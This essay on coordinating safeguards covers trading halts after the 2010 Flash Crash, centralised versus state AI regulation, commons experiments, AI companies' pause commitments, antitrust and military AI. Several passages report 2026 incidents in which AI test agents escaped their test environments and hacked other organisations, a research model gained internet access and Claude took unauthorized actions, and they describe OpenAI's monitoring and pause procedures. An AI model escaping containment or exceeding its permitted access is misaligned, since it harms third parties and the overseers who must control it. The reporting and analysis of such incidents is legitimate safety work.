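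### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented clash of this kind happened on the American stock market. The same shares trade on many competing exchanges, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Futures contracts based on those shares trade on a separate exchange in Chicago, overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 2010 each exchange had its own way of slowing trading in an emergency, and computers already did most of the trading.

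On 6 May share prices were falling because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. It used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. The two regulators' final joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes how high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and resold them to one another. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

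Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by 1.7 per cent, bringing its total fall since 2:41 to more than 5 per cent. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the rally that also restored order in the share market. It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also found that the price rebounded after the pause.

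The pause did not apply to shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation before trading resumed. This human review was sensible for each firm, but so many firms stopped at about the same time that some shares had almost no buyers left. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent.

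Most of the market escaped such extremes. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 86 per cent of securities never fell as much as 10 per cent below their 2:40 p.m. price. But between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their starting prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, using a cut-off they chose after the event.

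The exchanges' safeguards also worked against one another. When a share's price moved too fast on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the exchange slowed trading in it to give buyers time to arrive. Its rivals kept trading at full speed, and some orders went to them instead of waiting. Two exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, because it was responding too slowly. They were entitled to do this, but it cut them off from buyers there.

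The preliminary report treated this uneven slowing as one possible cause, and noted that some people thought New York's slowdown had helped by attracting buyers. The final report put more weight on the big sale and the disappearance of buyers. Either way, an exchange that slowed down alone risked losing business to those that didn't. A bank that keeps human review while its rivals drop it runs the same risk.

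### One stopping rule for every exchange

Within weeks of the crash, the exchanges introduced a common pause for individual shares whose prices moved too far. They replaced it in April 2013 with a plan called "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades at extreme prices.

The plan sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share, the band is normally 5 per cent either side, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for at least five minutes, and every other exchange has to stop trading it too. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) records that more than 90 per cent of spells at the edge end within five seconds, without a pause.

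The width of the band is a compromise between letting people trade at absurd prices and repeatedly stopping trades that reflect real news. When the exchanges proposed narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, their own data suggested that episodes could quadruple for ordinary shares. The exchanges expected traders to adapt, and the SEC approved the change on condition that it be reviewed later.

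The exchanges stayed independent in almost everything else. They still compete on fees and speed, and new ones still open. One of them, 24X, joined the plan in August 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *New Exchange Joins Volatility Squad*. But none can win business by continuing to trade while the others pause.

### What the common rule missed on 24 August 2015

The plan's first severe test came on 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. Within 15 minutes of the opening, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies had fallen at least 10 per cent below their previous closing price. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 trading halts that day. Exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, accounted for 1,058 of them. Those halts were in 327 products, an average of more than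 three each, while the other 80 per cent of such products had none.

The Investment Company Institute, which represents funds, argues in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that the halts themselves worked, but that the exchanges had never agreed on how to restart trading. Some held customers' orders during a halt, while others sent them back to brokers. NYSE Arca also limited how far a price could move when trading reopened. According to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, the SEC's staff found that this limit kept reopening prices closer together but left many orders unfilled. If the permitted price was still too low or too high, the product could soon hit its price band and stop trading again.

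A separate rule is meant to pause the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent. It did not take effect that morning, though the biggest fund that tracks the index fell by 7.8 per cent. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's summary, explains that the index used prices from each share's home exchange. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest and showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent. Every exchange depended on that one number, so it was a possible source of common-cause failure for the whole market.

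In November 2017 the exchanges changed the plan so that trading in a halted share can't resume anywhere until its home exchange has held a reopening auction. They also aligned their auction rules. The SEC reported in 2019 that reopenings had been stable since then, including during the volatile trading of February 2018, though there had been no shock like August 2015. The market-wide pause stopped trading on four days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread.

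Independent exchanges therefore needed a shared rule for when to stop trading, reliable data to trigger it and a shared rule for restarting it. They took almost three years after the Flash Crash to put the price bands into effect, and 27 months after August 2015 to fix the restart. They also had big advantages over anyone who tries this with AI. Prices are public and precise, a five-minute pause does little harm, and the SEC has legal authority over every exchange.

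A similar rule could still work for a widely used scoring system. Suppose one supervisor plants test files and discovers that the system misreads the income of self-employed people. If only one bank went back to officers, it would have to pay for them while its 39 rivals did not. If all 40 had to suspend automatic refusals of self-employed applicants at the same time, none would lose customers to the others by stopping. The rule would also have to name who decides when the system is safe to use again, and that body shouldn't rely only on the software company's tests.

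### Agents that left their test environments

The European Commission is now dealing with a possible gap in the law on AI testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and hacked into other organisations' systems.

The Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and then sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

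Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies. Formal proceedings could begin this month, but Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, writes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the decision may slip to January. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

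Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. On a plain reading, this exclusion covers a laboratory's tests of an unreleased model, even if they go badly. But it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a working computer system is acting in those conditions.

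That exception fits awkwardly too, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and the companies never intended to test their agents on other people's systems. The Commission may have a stronger case if the models, or closely related ones, were already on sale, because developers of the most powerful models on the EU market must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents.

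If the exemption applies, nobody in the EU supervises the safety of tests before release. Laws against hacking still apply, and victims can sue, but police and courts normally step in after the damage is done. If the exemption doesn't apply, the AI Office and the authorities in California, where both companies are based, could each reasonably leave the technical investigation to the other. The Commission would do well to settle who investigates, whichever way the legal question goes.

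### What a single authority would gain and lose

Gaps like these are one reason to consider putting a single body in charge. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, examine that idea at the international level using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They define centralisation as the degree to which one institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues, so governance can be partly centralised.

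One advantage of a single authority is power. The World Trade Organization is influential enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures that might conflict with its rules. Environmental governance has no such centre, and its treaties have sometimes worked against one another. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to chemicals called HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to amend the protocol.

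A single body also saves money. Poorer countries and campaign groups can't afford to send people to dozens of meetings, and AI regulators would otherwise compete for the same few technical experts.

The first drawback of a single authority is delay. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cutting them by 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be especially slow, because a few countries have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more about AI than governments do. They also describe a dilemma between breadth and depth, in which strict rules deter countries from joining and rules that everyone accepts tend to be weak. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for example, removed many legal obligations so that the United States could join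 without a vote in the Senate.

A central body can also be brittle. It gives lobbyists a single target, although Cihon and colleagues concede that powerful companies can also afford to lobby in every forum of a decentralised system. If a central body fails, its failure may discredit later attempts. A decentralised system collapses only if all its parts fail at once, though common-cause failures make that more likely.

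They don't think history settles whether to centralise. A well-designed central body could help, but locking in a bad one could be worse than having none. They therefore recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps without being told to. This advice dates from 2020, when there was more time to watch. It also concerns international bodies, which have to persuade countries to join, whereas a national government can overrule its states.

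### The American fight over pre-emption

In the United States, supporters of a single authority want the federal government to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed in December.

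President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relies on indirect pressure. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and agencies to consider withholding some federal funding from states that have them. It also asked for a draft national law that would override conflicting state laws except in some areas, such as child safety and states' own use of AI.

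The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress would bar states from regulating the development of AI, and from unduly burdening its use for anything that would be lawful without AI. The second restriction could threaten state laws that require human review. An insurer's employee can lawfully refuse to cover a treatment, so a state law that forbids software to do the same might not survive, depending on what courts consider an undue burden.

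Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill combined pre-emption with new federal duties for developers, including a duty of care towards users. Democrats in the House proposed the GUARDRAILS Act, which would cancel the executive order. None of this had displaced the states' frontier laws by early December 2026.

The court cases haven't settled much either. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined x.AI's lawsuit against Colorado's first AI law, arguing that the law's rules on discrimination violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law the next month, before a court ruled on that question. In a separate x.AI case, a federal judge declined in March to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

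The administration argues more broadly that such laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. That argument will be hard to win after a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. The Court held that a state law isn't invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. The ruling protects market-access controls like those California has used for cars, unless Congress overrides them.

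AI companies and investors, including OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and hurt small ones most. Some add that a large state shouldn't make policy for the whole country. Republican and Democratic attorneys general from 40 states and territories opposed the ten-year ban, arguing that states had dealt with real harms while Congress had passed no comparable protection. Privacy groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, as federal rules on medical privacy already do.

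### A minimum or a ceiling

The word "pre-emption" covers very different arrangements. A federal law can set a minimum, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Congress can also impose a ceiling without any federal rules if it blocks state laws and passes none of its own, as the House voted to do in 2025.

The same federal text can have very different effects depending on whether it sets a minimum or a ceiling for state law. Suppose Congress copied California's frontier law. If the federal version were a minimum, it would extend that law's duties to the whole country and leave Illinois free to require its yearly audits. If it were a ceiling, it would abolish the audits before the first one took place.

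Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a state's own rule on human review is weak, and a 30 per cent chance that the federal rule is weak, either because companies have captured the federal authority or because it has chosen to let machines decide. If both rules apply and the two chances are independent, there is a 15 per cent chance that a resident has only weak protection.

| Arrangement | Chance of only weak protection |
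|---|---|
| State rules only | 50% |
| Federal ceiling that replaces state rules | 30% |
| Federal minimum that states may exceed | 15% |

So people in badly governed states gain from either kind of federal rule, but only the minimum also protects them from a bad federal government. The 15 per cent figure is optimistic, since the same lobbying could weaken both state and federal rules. If the federal rule were weak only in states whose own rules were also weak, the minimum would do no better than the ceiling.

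A minimum leaves the patchwork of state laws in place, which is costly for companies. If each state's separate requirements cost a company $50,000 a year, all fifty would cost $2.5 million, which is half the revenue of a company that earns $5 million and 0.5 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. The industry's argument is therefore much stronger for small companies that sell hiring or lending software than for frontier developers. The three state laws on frontier developers share most of their text and put the fullest duties only on large companies. Common definitions and a single reporting form would remove much of the cost without limiting how strict a state can be.

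Insisting that central rules set only a minimum can also leave some people without protection. In 2022 a broad federal privacy bill with support from both parties stalled, partly because California's representatives objected that it would override the state's stronger protections. Americans in states without their own privacy laws still lack broad privacy protection.

### When the single authority is the one that gives way

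Banking provides good evidence of what a ceiling can do. In January 2004 the OCC, which depended on fees from the national banks it supervised, exempted them from state laws against predatory lending.

Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar studied the results in *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019). National banks in states with such laws began to issue more mortgages with penalties for early repayment, compared with national banks in states without such laws. In places where national banks had a large share of the market, lenders that still had to obey the state laws sold more of the complicated mortgages that those laws didn't restrict. The federal regulator had removed a safeguard for some lenders, and competition spread the effect to others. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress made it harder for the OCC to override state law.

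A federal AI authority could have a similar problem even if it did not depend on fees. Pre-emption would stop American states from undercutting one another, but the national government still competes with other countries. The December 2025 order presents a light national policy as a way to keep the country's lead in AI. An authority with that goal has a reason to treat human review as a delay, in its own work as well as in companies'. If federal rules were a ceiling and the authority chose wrongly, no state could keep a stricter rule for comparison.

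I think this favours centralising the functions that fail when centres act separately: the trigger for an emergency stop, the rules for restarting, and incident reporting. The case for also removing states' power to demand more review is much weaker. A state that demands too much review mostly raises costs, which it can reverse, while a national authority that demands too little may remove both the reviewers and the evidence.

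If Congress still wants a ceiling, it could give it an expiry date. Cihon and colleagues mention sunset clauses as a way to keep institutions from becoming rigid. A ceiling that lapsed after three years would give companies uniform rules until then, and Congress would have to defend the results to renew it. Without an expiry date, the states would need a majority in both houses and probably the president's signature to get their powers back.

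## Whether competitors can agree to keep people in control

Competitors could hold each other to a safeguard by agreement, without a central authority. All five banks in the second review game would gain from such an agreement, but each would be tempted to break it. How long the agreement lasts depends on how soon the others notice a breach and what they can do about it.

### What made agreements last in the laboratory

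Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this on students playing for money. In each round, eight players divided their tokens between a private investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a shared resource, which paid

23 − 0.25X

cents per token, where X was the total number of tokens in it. Every token a player added lowered the return on everyone else's.

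The group earns the most when its members put a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource, which brings in 324 cents more per round than private investment alone. But players who each maximise their own earnings put in eight tokens apiece, or 64 in total. The group then gains only 128 cents per round, 39 per cent of the possible gain.

Players who had 25 tokens each and could not communicate did even worse. The researchers then let some groups talk, some players pay a fee to fine another player, and some groups do both.

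| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking more than doubled the gain even though nobody could enforce a promise, so Hobbes was partly wrong. Fines without talk were nearly useless, because players spent so much on punishing one another, sometimes in revenge. Groups that agreed on a plan and also chose to have fines did best, but there were only a few of them, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with. Groups that turned down the option of fines got 56 per cent, about the same as those that had only talked.

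Agreements were also much easier to keep when each player had ten tokens instead of 25. With ten, groups that talked repeatedly got nearly all of the possible gain. The payoff formula suggests this is because a player with fewer tokens can do less damage by cheating. If everyone has agreed to put in 4.5 tokens and one player puts in everything, the group still gets 98 per cent of the possible gain when players have ten tokens, but only 68 per cent when they have 25. Better AI resembles a larger stock of tokens, because it increases the damage that one company can do by breaking an agreement.

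### What lobster fishers have and AI developers lack

Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she set out eight design principles that the lasting systems tended to share. Two of them concern enforcement. The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to the users, and penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious offences. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies and found the principles well supported.

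In Maine's harbor gangs, for example, a lobster fisher who finds a stranger's trap in the gang's waters may first tie a knot around the buoy as a warning. If the stranger comes back, someone cuts the trap loose. The warning takes almost no effort, allows for an honest mistake, and reassures the rest of the gang that somebody is watching.

AI developers can't watch one another like this, because they train and use their most advanced models inside their own data centres. The second review game gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Suppose its five firms agree to keep review, and all drop it for good once they discover that one has cheated. Keeping the agreement is worth −1 per round to each firm. A cheat gets 0 until the others notice, and −2 per round from then on. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, and cheating stays hidden for L rounds, the agreement holds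 as long as

δᴸ ≥ 0.5.

If each round lasts a month and there is a 10 per cent chance each month that somebody wins the race outright, the agreement can survive cheating that stays hidden for up to six months. If the chance is 30 per cent, the rivals must detect cheating within one month. Rivals who think the race is nearly over therefore need much better monitoring than fishers who expect to share a bay for decades.

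*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says the leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research. It describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and says the world lacks the tools to slow down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

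Three more of Ostrom's principles are hard to meet. A lasting system has clear boundaries, but new developers keep entering the AI race, some of them in countries whose companies have signed no agreement. The people who share a resource need a cheap way to settle disputes, but AI companies have no common body that could rule on whether one of them broke a promise. Governments must also let those people organise, but competition law may prevent AI companies from doing so.

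### Promises that depend on rivals

Without an agreement, companies have mostly made separate promises that they can relax if their rivals do less. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy models with dangerous capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. But it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also says it would remain more protective than the other developer.

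These limits are better than none, but they tie OpenAI's minimum safeguards to whichever rival is least careful. Relaxing safeguards in response to a reckless rival also exposes the public to a second risk, whereas a fine hurts whoever broke the agreement.

An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Nobody outside the company has to agree that a rival's safeguards are worse. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties. It uses the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond those duties. Regulators will probably find those extra practices harder to enforce.

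Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training or deployment if its models approached dangerous capabilities before adequate safeguards were ready (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

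Anthropic's revised policy relies on what the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and the company will grade its own progress towards them, according to The Greek Courier (2026). TIME reported that Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders think both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. But if the leader stops and its rivals don't, one of them eventually catches up, and the promise no longer applies.

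Kaplan's reasoning is still hard to dismiss. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the world may end up with more dangerous AI and one fewer careful developer. But every company can reason the same way, and a promise that companies abandon under competitive pressure can't do much to reduce that pressure.

### Pauses that companies chose

Companies have nevertheless paused, usually after something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped test agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let them resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on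 the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

During this time, OpenAI gave its staff a larger role in stopping dangerous activity. Automated detectors now check the models' internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff who can't conclusively rule out a breach within 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity.

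This is much closer to effective human review than an approval prompt that people click through hundreds of times, because staff see few cases and the work stops if they are unsure. But the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for research.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

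Anthropic temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity tests after its own incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each company had its own reason to stop, so the two pauses are weak evidence that restraint by one company leads another to follow. Both asked METR to review the incidents, according to Fortune (2026), which gave outsiders some access to what had happened. The companies still decided for themselves when to start again.

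### How much a six-week delay slows the race

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

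Anthropic's delay of one training run probably does little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it pushes dangerous capabilities back by two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continued during the delay.

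Both assessments can be right. Anthropic could lose much of its lead over a rival by pausing for six weeks, while the public gains only a few days. A company that pauses alone may therefore give up a lot for a small benefit, most of which goes to other people.

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay, although companies sometimes cite the loss of investment as a reason not to slow down. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh 2026, citing Reuters). Other parts of the announcement may have contributed to the rise, and investors may also have expected the delay to cost little.

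Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models for 14 days after training it. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Each model helps to build the next, so waiting slows this process and the effect accumulates over successive models. Waiting also gives people time to test a model before it influences the next one.

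The AI Futures Project's model has produced these estimates:

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
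| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers continue to use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even the longer wait would provide much less time than that. All of these numbers come from one forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so they are better for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

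Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could probably tell whether staff had used a new model too early. But Anthropic itself invited them and decided how long staff should wait.

The companies' commitments differ in their conditions, but the company remains the final judge in every case.

| Commitment | Condition | Who can check |
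|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards before deployment | OpenAI may relax them if a rival releases a risky system with weaker ones | Its advisory group, leadership and board |
| Anthropic's promise to delay development | Anthropic leads and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Anthropic grades itself |
| OpenAI's pauses | Until OpenAI considers the work safe to resume | OpenAI, with METR reviewing the July incident |
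| Anthropic's six-week delay | Longer if Anthropic thinks it necessary | Anthropic and the evaluators it admits |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Applies to models that advance the frontier, as an experiment | Anthropic and the evaluators it admits |

### From separate promises to shared ones

Amodei thinks competition can spread safeguards as well as erode them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. Those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. A careless company loses good staff, which works a little like a penalty.

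Anthropic's influence on its rivals probably works best for practices that applicants can see and that cost little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

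The accord gives the companies a common text and some monitoring, but no penalties. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that banking supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. He doubts that invited evaluators can do the same job. The experiments are slightly more encouraging, since talk alone helped. But the students could see the token total after every round, so they at least knew when somebody had cheated.

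OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a real agreement. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a series of capability limits that no developer would pass without showing that its safeguards were adequate. The first check directly concerns human control because it would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company can lose ground by holding back alone, but can decide more calmly if its rivals have to follow the same rule. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or what a company would have to show.

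### When an agreement looks like a cartel

Competitors that agree to keep people in control may break competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to delay better products looks much like a cartel's agreement to produce less. Intending to protect the public does not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

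In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American courts usually require more than public statements of support to find an illegal agreement. Companies may lawfully ask the government for regulation, and may copy one another if each decides independently. But if the subscribers win, the companies could owe three times the damages, so their lawyers have good reason to discourage even legitimate talks.

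Under antitrust law, a company can safely announce that it will pause whatever its rivals do, but in a prisoner's dilemma this would put it at a severe disadvantage. Offering to pause if its rivals do would disadvantage it much less, but is legally riskier because it invites an agreement.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work did not have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

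They have good reason to be cautious, because rivals can also agree to make a product less safe. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. A broad exemption for AI safety could protect a similar agreement to provide only the least human review that customers will accept.

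Regulators could issue guidance that allows companies to share information about incidents and test methods but still forbids them to discuss prices or customers. Joint limits on training would be legally safer if a public body set them, much as the SEC approves the rules for halting trading that American stock exchanges share. The companies could then all slow down without making a private agreement. Rival states don't have that option, because no authority stands above them.

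### Human control of weapons

After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the American and Chinese governments each published a statement that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statements are short and not legally binding, and they do not define control or provide for inspections. Even so, the two countries agreed on this when they agreed on little else about military AI.

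Attempts to agree on broader rules have been less successful. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group had until 2026 to draft by consensus the elements of a possible agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group's mandate has run out, and no treaty limiting these weapons is in force.

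In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 to urge the group working on autonomous weapons to finish, but the United States and Russia voted against. The group decides by consensus, so either country can block an agreement, and an agreement without them would leave out two of the countries most able to build such weapons. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and the United States and China were not among them.

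A company can sometimes impose a limit where governments have not. Anthropic's usage policy barred the US military from using its model Claude for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After talks failed in February 2026, the Pentagon stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation normally meant for suppliers that threaten national security. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

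Altman said that OpenAI's contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, but critics thought its wording left the military much more freedom. Outsiders can't tell how much the two companies' limits differ in practice unless they can see how the military uses the models.

Having several suppliers can help a government insist on safeguards, but in this case having another supplier let the Pentagon take a hard line and helped it remove one. Anthropic also lost a large customer within days because of the dispute, which other companies will remember when they write their own policies.

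On 9 November 2026, governments and companies tried to make joint commitments in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

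The shared alerts could still be valuable, because a company that learns early of a rival's accident may avoid repeating it. A company also gives up little by sharing a warning, so it has little reason to break that part of the agreement. A promise to slow down would be much harder to keep while major competitors remain outside the agreement.

### Why the nuclear rule was easier to accept

In the review game, human control of a nuclear launch has a high value v, because a mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it. The business or military advantage b of giving up that control is small. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm.

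A country that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack would gain little by automating the decision to launch. The United States keeps part of its arsenal on submarines that an enemy can't easily find, so its president doesn't need to respond within seconds. China's forces are smaller and more vulnerable, but China has long planned to retaliate instead of firing first. Both governments could therefore promise to keep a person in charge of the launch decision without giving up anything they wanted.

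The advantage of delegating to AI is larger on a battlefield. If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone can continue only if it can find its own target without a human operator. A missile defence system may have only seconds to respond. Mistakes also mostly harm soldiers and civilians elsewhere, so the side that delegates has less reason to avoid them.

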